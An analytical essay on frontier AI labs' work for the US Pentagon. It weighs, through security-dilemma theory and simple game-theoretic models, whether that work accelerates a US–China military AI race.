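# Does Frontier AI Labs' Defense Work Accelerate a US–China Military AI Race?

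## What the labs do for the Pentagon, and the claim that it feeds a race

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. At the start of 2024 OpenAI still forbade any military use of its models. By September 2026 more than half of the US defense department's three million staff had used frontier models through the department's own portal, and several labs had agreed to put their models on its networks for secret data. (The Trump administration renamed the department the Department of War in 2025. Most people still call it the Pentagon.)

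Critics say that this work speeds up a military AI race between the United States and China. They argue that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sees the best American models going into American command posts and speeds up its own programs. Washington then cites the Chinese programs as a reason to go faster, and both sides end up with less tested systems and are less likely to agree on limits. Others reply that China would build the same things regardless, that American abstention would only invite pressure, or that Beijing worries far more about chips than about contracts. Much of the disagreement depends on how much the labs actually do for the Pentagon.

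### From a ban to the classified networks

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned use for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new text still prohibited using the service to harm people, and gave weapons as an example, but it dropped the general ban on military use, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A company spokesperson explained that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

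Other companies moved the same way within the year. Meta had barred the military from using its Llama models, and Anthropic had built its Claude model to be "harmless". *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that by November 2024 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all declared military work acceptable and were looking for it. In 2018, when Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, its chief executive promised not to develop AI for weapons. The company dropped that pledge in 2025. The motives Hays reported were mostly commercial and domestic. Models had become very expensive to build, investors had begun to describe defense work as patriotic, and layoffs had made employees less willing to protest. When Hays wrote, the work was small, mostly tests and routine tasks such as labeling and sorting data.

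Anthropic was the first of the labs on the Pentagon's classified systems because it agreed to build Claude into the software of Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for secret work. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million, and on July 14 it announced matching awards for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The money was for "agentic" tools, which carry out the steps of a task instead of only answering questions. CDAO (2025) promised these tools for warfighting, intelligence and business systems. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini was available early on, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined in August 2026.

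Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed the AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and ordered seven projects to set the pace, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release, and he wanted contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept classified work without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth shut the company out in March.

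OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced such agreements with eight firms: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for secret data. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker and Oracle chiefly sells databases and computing, though the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies. Only three of the eight come from the group that won the 2025 awards.

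### What the models do there

Most of the use is office work. When OpenAI described its own award in 2025, it mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense. The number of users grew fast. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about half a million used it nearly every day. The official count in May 2026 had been 1.3 million. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, so the two officials were probably counting different things.

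In September 2026, reporters published more than 400 pages of records, obtained through a lawsuit, on the four 2025 awards. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The listed fields include logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". All four labs also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which goes well beyond selling software. The Pentagon may give them test data for military tasks and brief them on operations, threats and plans. In return, the labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises called tabletop exercises. Google was to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of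 adversaries".

Under its amended contract of February 27, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its models, and the Pentagon may send those engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run wars. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the labs are far more closely integrated into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. The information-sharing terms seem to support her view. The records are much less useful on particular weapons or operations, because the government redacted the later additions to what it was buying. OpenAI, the only one of the four labs to comment, said that its signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

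Many military uses of AI fall between office work and strikes, in planning and analysis. PYMNTS's *US Military Expands AI Investment With $800 Million in Contracts* describes Thunderforge, a planning tool the Pentagon began in March 2025 with Google and Microsoft, which combines intelligence and sensor data and proposes courses of action to a human commander. Claude helped analysts with imagery and other intelligence. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model after the ban. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times report from August 2026, officials describe a search for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Of all the reported uses, this search is the most directly aimed at China, and it has little to do with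 the widely reported contracts.

### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in Caracas. Six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters repeated the story in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether Claude or any other model was used in a specific operation. If the report is right, it is still unclear what Claude did, because "used" could mean summarizing a file or choosing a landing site.

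The evidence on Iran is better. In the New York Times's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), two people familiar with the technology confirmed that US forces were using Anthropic's models in the war that began at the end of February. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used them for "target identification" among other things, even though Hegseth had by then banned the company. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, helps staff analyze intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in May that forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis, takes this figure from the American trade press.

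It is hard to say how much of that tempo is due to the frontier labs. Project Maven predates today's large language models, and much of what it does, such as spotting vehicles in video or merging maps, does not require a chatbot. The Pentagon had removed all of Anthropic's tools from Maven by August, while the war was still going on. The labs may not know how much they contributed either. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the war's first day, he said he did not know. The Fudan analysts examined the same strike and declined to attribute it to an AI system because the public evidence was too thin.

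### How much money is involved

The four awards total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option, which it does not have to do. Breaking Defense (2025) reported at the time that the government had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The Department of War's notice of Anthropic's award gives the same sum, $1,999,998. Nine months later, at the end of March 2026, HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012* still showed about $2.0 million for OpenAI, or one percent of the announced value. The entry covers a single agreement, and money for classified work could well go through other agreements or through cloud providers. The Pentagon gave no values for the May 2026 agreements.

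Even the contract ceilings are small relative to the companies' finances. *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (Breaking Defense, 2025) notes that OpenAI was taking in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025 and had raised $40 billion from investors that March. At that rate, a full $200 million would have been two percent of one year's revenue. Civilian money pays for the models, and they would exist without the Pentagon's business. Anything defense work adds to a race therefore has to come from putting the models to military use, since it can hardly come from financing them.

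Discussions of the labs' defense work often cite a far larger number, the $55 billion that the administration asked Congress to give the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million, according to a Military Times report that Fudan University cites. That figure is a request for spending on autonomous weapons, not a measure of the labs' work for the Pentagon, and the published contract records do not connect any of it to a frontier lab. Some of the money could still reach the labs, since the 2025 contracts mention "autonomous systems" as a field for refining the models.

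### What would count as a race

An arms race is a build-up by two rivals that is faster than usual and in which each side's effort is partly a response to the other's. The second condition matters more. If two armies both buy many trucks because trucks have become cheap, they are not racing, even though each may alarm the other's planners. Military AI could easily be a similar case, because commercial models improved quickly in both countries, and both militaries would have wanted them even if they had no interest in each other.

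American officials do speak of a race. Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in the January memorandum, and in September the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported. Yet the memorandum names no rival country. It has "adversaries" and "the enemy", and where Hegseth explained what fuels the race, he pointed to the pace of innovation in America's own private sector. On that evidence the Pentagon is hurrying at least partly because its suppliers are. (A classified annex may tell a different story.)

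Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre described an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organization learns to use the technology well. One reason for his doubt is that AI made up roughly one percent of the US defense budget. That share may rise. The Pentagon spends about a trillion dollars a year, so the $55 billion for autonomous warfare, if Congress grants it, would be more than five percent by itself, although much of it would presumably buy airframes and explosives. Scharre does fear an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other's machines decide faster, and which could go on for years without being visible in either country's budget.

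The claim that lab defense work accelerates a race is really four claims in a row.

1. The work adds to American military capability, or Beijing believes it does. The comparison has to be with what the Pentagon would have had otherwise. By August 2026 it had replaced Claude in nearly all the systems that once used it, officials told the New York Times, so one lab's refusal subtracts little. A refusal by all of them would be a different matter.
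2. Beijing notices. Chinese leaders and planners would have to pay attention to the labs' contracts in particular, and not just to American AI in general.
3. Beijing responds with something it would not otherwise have done, or not so soon. A program that the PLA had already planned does not count, even if a Chinese official later points to OpenAI to justify it.
4. The response makes things more dangerous or closes off restraint. China might respond by hardening its networks against intrusion, for instance, and that need not harm anyone.

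All four steps have to hold. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41 percent chance. So people can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. The third step is the hardest to show because it depends on what China would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

"Accelerate" can mean that governments spend more or that they deploy AI sooner. The labs' direct contribution to higher spending looks small in the published figures, but the American evidence for earlier deployment is much stronger. An official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had a new version of Gemini running within four days of its commercial release, and Hegseth made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models. Contracts with the labs make such a schedule possible, but computing capacity still limits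 deployment. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley, the AI chief, said the department doesn't have enough of it to put AI into everything.

"Accelerate" can also mean weaker safeguards. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. The memorandum lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. Two of the documents that The Intercept obtained suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals, but both parties say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such term. If the PLA responded by weakening its own safeguards, it might cut testing or give officers less time to check a machine's recommendations.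 Neither step would need a larger budget, and foreign analysts would struggle to detect either.

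## The case that lab defense work deepens the security dilemma

Critics who expect China to respond to the labs' defense work think fear is enough to make it do so, and they don't usually assume that China is aggressive. *AI Safety Meets the War Machine* (2026), a column, makes this case most bluntly. It grants that the United States may get away with using AI against a country like Venezuela, but says that stronger opponents will have to build military AI of their own and that the result will be "a full-tilt arms race".

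Other critics worry as much about talk of a race as about the weapons. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, whose director, Verity Harding, was DeepMind's first global head of policy. The contributors warn that describing AI as an arms race can be self-fulfilling, whether or not that is accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies. Khlaaf argues that the race story helps the industry win government favors and "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". According to AI Now's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry has used the story since the mid-2010s, for instance to oppose a federal data protection law.

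Khlaaf is skeptical of the race itself, and spoke to The Intercept of a "purported AI arms race". A race that begins as a sales pitch can still become real if the Pentagon loosens its testing rules because of the pitch and Chinese planners react to the looser rules. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, sees the Pentagon adopting the habits of the companies it buys from. Schwarz objects in *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that "move fast and break things" is not a fit motto for a conscientious military.

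In the strongest version of the argument, a Chinese planner wants only safety but cannot tell what the American models on secret networks are for, how many there are, or whether there will be much warning before they change. The companies that make them used to refuse military work and now accept it. A careful planner would assume the worst and prepare for it, and an American planner who saw those preparations would do the same.

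### Fear without aggression

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, as Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* recounts. It describes a situation in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. Herz reasoned that where no higher authority protects anyone, each group gathers power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to do the same. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time. He saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that two adversaries could come to recognize each other's fear.

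In a 1976 book, Robert Jervis, another political scientist, developed the idea into the spiral model, which holds that threats and build-ups provoke a fearful rival and so leave both sides worse off. The opposing deterrence model holds that weakness encourages an ambitious rival. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, takes that view when he says the West has "lost deterrence" against China (quoted in the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*). A spiral can occur even when both sides are rational. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the spiral model's "rational foundation" because states that seek only security can still end up competing.

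Misjudgment makes the security dilemma worse. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes leaders who do not see that their own arms alarm others, and so take the other side's reaction as proof of bad intent. During the 1949 Senate hearings on NATO, a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Chinese complaint about American AI models in command posts would count as evidence of China's aggressive intent.

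Jervis thought leaders should not always assume that a rival is merely frightened. British leaders in the 1930s, with the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

### Applying the theory to AI models

The dilemma is stronger in some periods than in others, and Jervis explained the difference with two variables. One is whether offense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fort can guard a border but cannot cross it, so a state that builds only forts reveals something about its plans. The variables combine into four possible worlds:

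| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: arming for safety threatens others, and striking first pays | A security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

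General-purpose models belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where offense and defense can't be distinguished. Finding a flaw in a network is the first step toward either repairing it or breaking in. OpenAI says its Pentagon work includes cyber defense, and the National Security Agency has looked for weak points in Chinese networks, apparently with models of the same general kind. An outsider couldn't tell from the model itself which job it was doing. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far for heavy tanks, which are plainly more useful to an attacker, but it seems about right for a language model.

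Secrecy may help a rival tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis noted that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Attacks that exploit a software flaw depend on surprise, because they stop working once the software's owner learns of the flaw and repairs it. A state that reports the flaws its models find therefore gives up some ability to attack, but its rival still can't know how many flaws it has kept secret.

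It is much less clear whether AI favors attackers or defenders. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a defender has to fix them all, but the defender can run the same model over its own code first. Khlaaf pointed out to The Intercept that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents show that models can carry out attacks, but not that a prepared defender would lose.

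Nuclear weapons also weaken the most pessimistic version of this argument. Jervis argued that when both sides can retaliate after any attack, the effect is the same as if defense had the advantage, and neither side has a purely military reason to match every step the other takes. China has nuclear weapons, so a better planning tool at an American headquarters does not endanger its survival. Beijing would be much more afraid if it believed AI could find its missiles or disable its command systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that some writers expect AI to upset nuclear deterrence, but stresses how demanding the technical conditions would be. The critics therefore have a stronger case when they argue that offense is hard to tell from defense than when they argue that the attacker has an advantage.

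AI models are also hard for outsiders to observe. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers for analysts to count, but a model is a file, and the data center that runs it may serve both a bank and a military staff on the same day. Inspection can therefore do much less than Jervis expected to reassure two sides that are each willing to cooperate if the other does. He also assumed that a peaceful state could usually wait, because a rival preparing to attack would need a long time to build the weapons and could seldom hide them. But the Pentagon can start using a new model within days of its release, and an update can change what a model will refuse to do without outsiders being able to see it.

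Classification hides the limits on military use of the labs' models as well as the uses themselves. OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", and the government blacked out all of it in the copy The Intercept obtained. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, although the government had not yet handed over their contracts for the classified networks. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn from these records that limits may exist, but not what they are. The limits OpenAI has made public would not reassure the analyst much either. The ban on domestic surveillance protects Americans, and none of the limits plainly rules out a search for weak points in Chinese networks.

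### The arithmetic of restraint

Jervis borrowed a story from Rousseau to show how two sides that both prefer peace can fail to get it. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the rest to stay. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose that China and the United States each choose whether to hold back on military AI or to race, and that the outcomes are worth this much to China (the numbers are only illustrative):

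| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **China races** | 3 | 2 |

China's best outcome is mutual restraint, and its worst is restraining alone. Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will show restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4p to China, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3.

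If the labs join the American effort, Chinese forces that held back would face an opponent with better planning and targeting, so the value to China of restraining alone falls from 0 to −2. Restraint is then worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and it beats racing only if p exceeds 0.8. A government in Beijing that put the chance of American restraint at 75 percent would have held back before the labs joined but would race afterward, even though its own aims had not changed. Jervis believed that the fear of holding back while the other side does not drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb program, for example, said that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

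The labs' participation can also lower p, the estimated probability of American restraint. If Chinese leaders take the labs' change of policy as a sign that this restraint is weakening, they might revise p from 0.75 to 0.6. That drop would be enough to make them race, even if restraining while the United States races were no worse for China than before.

The labs help shape Washington's estimate of how likely China is to show restraint. Their 2025 contracts require them to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" as well as briefings. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies, including an arms race. A forecast that exaggerated Chinese progress could make Washington think restraint less likely even if nothing had changed in China. The records don't include the briefings, so there is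 no way to check whether this has happened.

The same arithmetic limits the critics' case. The greater danger of restraining alone changes Beijing's choice only if it puts the chance of American restraint between 2/3 and 0.8. If Chinese leaders already thought that chance was one in three, they were racing before OpenAI changed its usage policy. Anyone in Beijing who has read Hegseth's January memorandum would find it hard to put the chance as high as two in three. The critics' best reply is that restraint involves several decisions. China has to decide how long to test a targeting system, how much time to give an officer to check it, and whether to connect it to nuclear command. Each decision has its own threshold, and Beijing may still be close enough to some of them for the labs' work to matter.

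The result also depends on China preferring mutual restraint to a lead of its own. If racing alone were worth 5 to China instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every value of p. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no amount of reassurance makes restraint the better choice. Repeated rounds help, as Jervis pointed out, because each side then has future cooperation to lose. People who think China wants to dominate the region are in effect disputing the value of 3, and better evidence about the labs would not settle the matter for them.

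### Whether the labs differ from other contractors

Foreign governments learn little new when Lockheed Martin wins another missile contract, but there are two reasons to think they learn more when a frontier AI lab takes on defense work. First, the labs have the leading models, which the Pentagon could not have built in time by itself. Second, the labs had publicly refused military work in their usage policies and pledges. While those refusals stood, a Chinese analyst could read them and have some reason to think that the best American models were not being used to help choose targets.

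Refusals by single companies never held the Pentagon back for long. After Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on with the work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Maven is now a permanent program. Schneier notes in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that OpenAI reached its deal within hours of President Trump's order against Anthropic, and that the top models now perform about equally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* adds that several defense contractors soon began moving to other suppliers. Employees at the labs seem to have understood the problem. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and about a hundred at OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to "stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.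 Only a joint refusal would have limited the Pentagon, and the labs had already been accepting military work for more than a year by the time of the letter.

The weakest step in the critics' argument is the assumption that Beijing distinguishes between the labs and the government. In a paper on how the US government could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest consider whether the government is the wrong target when private companies build the technology. They answer that the government can buy what it needs, as the 2025 awards show, and that its ties with the companies may grow closer. They add that rivals may believe in close ties even where few exist. Their example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. They quote Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state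 power.

If PLA researchers saw a Go program as an American state asset, OpenAI's old ban probably did little to reassure them, and they learned little when OpenAI lifted it. This weakens the claim that the labs' turn to defense work lowers Beijing's estimate of American restraint, but doesn't refute it, because suspecting that a company would help in a war is different from reading a contract that sends its engineers to combatant commands. The claim that the labs' work makes it riskier for China to hold back alone is stronger, since that risk depends on what American forces can do with the models. Critics therefore have a better case about military capability than about what the labs' work signals to Beijing.

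The more Beijing sees the labs as an arm of the state, the less their refusal to do defense work could reassure it, which is awkward for anyone who wants them to refuse.

### What could reassure a rival

A costly signal is an act that credibly shows a state's or firm's intent because one with other intentions would not accept the losses it brings. Patell and Guest ask which costly signals could work if the United States were about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and a rival were considering an attack to prevent it. The Pentagon's present tools are nowhere near that powerful, but the reasons most signals fail in this extreme case still help in judging what a lab's refusal could be worth as a signal.

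A cost that a state pays upfront to look peaceful does not affect whether it later acts aggressively. An aggressive state that pays m, and would gain V by exploiting its advantage afterward, ends up with V − m if it exploits and −m if it holds back. Since it loses m either way, it will readily pay m to buy time. A lab that turns down a Pentagon contract pays this kind of cost, and a small one, since such contracts bring in little compared with its civilian business. The cost also falls on the company rather than on the government whose intentions worry Beijing.

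With a public promise, by contrast, the sender faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. In Patell and Guest's model, such a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least V. They doubt that reputational damage would be enough when the prize is dominance, and they note that intentions change with the people in office. Google and OpenAI have already shown how easily a company can take back such a promise.

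The strongest option would be to make harmful use impossible, for instance with models that refuse to help attack another country. But a rival would find it very hard to verify either that the models it knows about have this property or that no secret ones exist. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also remove its refusals cheaply. Patell and Guest suggest another way to put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitments. Patell and Guest concede that this is far outside what Washington would consider today.

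The government could also take more ordinary measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and the Pentagon could give up the waivers that let it tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret weapons programs. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest consider each of these measures weak alone but hope that several together would be credible. Some could backfire. For example, a new Pentagon rule on AI weapons might persuade Beijing that such weapons were close. Montgomery (2006) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*. He argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ visibly and neither has the advantage. AI models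 do not meet the first condition.

However, partial reassurance can be enough. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which a rival is unsure of both American AI capabilities and Washington's intentions, because a modest signal may then tip its decision. In the assurance game, if the labs stayed out of defense work, a signal that raised Beijing's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 60 to 70 percent would make restraint worthwhile for Beijing. If the labs took part, that estimate would have to pass 80 percent, so Washington would need to offer much more reassurance.

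## The case that holding back would invite pressure from China

Defenders of the labs' Pentagon work think China's leaders want more than safety and would see American forces without the best AI as an easier opponent. They expect China would then press harder around Taiwan and inside American computer networks. People at Palantir have made this case for years. The company sells the Pentagon its Maven software, so it has a financial interest in persuading the Pentagon.

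Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told senators in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025) that Xi Jinping had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade. In an attached treatise, Sankar dates the loss of deterrence to about 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and China militarized the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Sankar's remedy is mostly industrial. The treatise argues that the capacity to keep producing weapons deters enemies, so commercial companies have to return to defense. Specialist contractors' share of American spending on major weapons has risen from 6 percent before the Berlin Wall fell to 86 percent now. In March 2026 Sankar applied the argument to AI companies, saying their work with the Pentagon was in the "national interest", according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026).

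Language models don't produce artillery shells, so the labs would have to contribute to deterrence through better planning and targeting, or through cyber operations. Beijing would also have to know about the contribution, because a secret capability can't deter an attack, even if it might help win the battle. In Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, Sankar says that the United States has "just started to restore deterrence", and points to the capture of Maduro and the operations against Iran. Those successes were against much weaker states, so they don't show that China became more cautious over Taiwan.

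Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) made a narrower argument when the Pentagon banned Anthropic. They said that finding and patching holes in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without the company's Mythos model, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and a senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting the model off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Their argument is about American capability, and it supports the case about China only if Chinese hackers would exploit the holes, which is plausible given their record.

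The dispute with Anthropic also raised the issue of reliability. In the treatise, Sankar called it "a tired excuse" to fear that commercial suppliers would switch off their products in wartime. By April 2026 some defense officials had that fear about Anthropic, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), though the company denies that it would let the military down. If Beijing thought a supplier might withdraw its model during a war over Taiwan, the model would deter it less.

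Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are less partisan. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), they want the Pentagon to build closer relationships with the labs, hiring their engineers and data scientists as well as licensing their models. They argue that Beijing expects whichever military adopts AI better to gain a major advantage, and that the PLA's rapid experiments will keep the gap narrow. They also expect the labs' experts to make adoption safer, so if the labs abstained, the Pentagon might end up with similar tools that it understands less well. But they accept part of the critics' case, warning that parallel experiments with targeting and cyber operations seem likely to lock the two countries into a rapid cycle of technological change.

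### Two models and two wars

The deterrence position rests on Jervis's deterrence model. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, sets out the steps. A state makes a concession and expects better behavior in return. The rival concludes that its threats worked, so it makes new demands and new threats. When the state refuses, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, and war follows. In this model both sides misjudge each other, whereas a spiral requires only one mistake, the belief that punishment will make the other side behave.

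The model rests on five strong assumptions, which Glaser (1992) lists in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*: the rival is highly expansionist, the two sides have few interests in common, the rival knows the other side has no aggressive aims against it, the rival reads concessions as weakness, and a state that gives way in one dispute loses credibility in others. If China knows the United States has no aggressive aims against it, its complaints about American military AI are insincere, and Washington has no Chinese fears to ease.

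The standard historical example is the 1930s. Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland in 1938, and a year later he doubted that they would fight for Poland. But according to *New Perspectives on Appeasement*, research in the British archives since the late 1960s has substantially revised the traditional picture of appeasement, while writers on international relations kept using the old one.

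The standard example of the spiral model is 1914. Germany lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both at once. Jervis argues that even a Germany content with its borders would almost have been forced into something like the Schlieffen Plan, which called for beating one enemy quickly before turning on the other. Some historians reply that Germany wanted a war and provoked it. Glaser points out that this alone would not refute the spiral model, because Germany might have wanted war out of fear.

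Refusing a defense contract fits neither case well. A lab that declines because its employees object is not giving in to a Chinese threat, so Beijing has less reason to conclude that threats work. The refusal also gives China nothing comparable to the Sudetenland, which had fortifications and factories that Germany could use. Chinese leaders might still take it as evidence that Americans are too divided to fight. Mike Gallagher, Palantir's head of defense, raised a related worry in Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China* (2024), that "cultural or political issues" would get in the way of modernization. Whether a refusal made Americans look divided would depend on how public the quarrel was, and a loud dispute between a lab and the Pentagon might do more harm than a company quietly not seeking a contract.

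### When racing always pays

In the assurance game that supports the critics' case, China gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The deterrence position in effect raises the payoff for racing alone, say, to 5, on the assumption that China wants the lead for what it could do with it.

The game is then the Prisoner's Dilemma, and China does better by racing whatever the United States does. If Beijing puts the probability of American restraint at p, its advantage from racing is 2 − p, which is never less than 1. Reassurance that raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce that advantage from 1.5 to 1.1, and China would still race.

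China's choice could change if racing alone were worth less to it. Suppose that American forces equipped with the labs' models could reduce the value of a Chinese lead to 3.5. Racing would then be worth 3.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 1.5p, and restraint, worth 4p, would be better if p exceeded 0.8. The labs' work would make a bargain possible where none was before, but only if Beijing also expected American restraint. The critics' point still applies. If the same models make restraining alone worth −2 to China instead of 0, restraint is worth 6p − 2, and p has to exceed 0.89, so a bargain is still possible but harder to reach.

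Repetition offers another way out. Suppose the game is played every year and both sides hold back at first. If China races, it gets 5 in that year and 2 in every later year, because the United States races too. Let d be the weight that Beijing gives to next year compared with this one. Restraint is better for China if 4/(1 − d) is at least 5 + 2d/(1 − d), which comes to d ≥ 1/3. A government that cares even moderately about the future would hold back. But slow detection is a realistic worry with software, and if Washington needed three years to notice the race, China would get 5 in each of those years and d would have to be at least 0.69.

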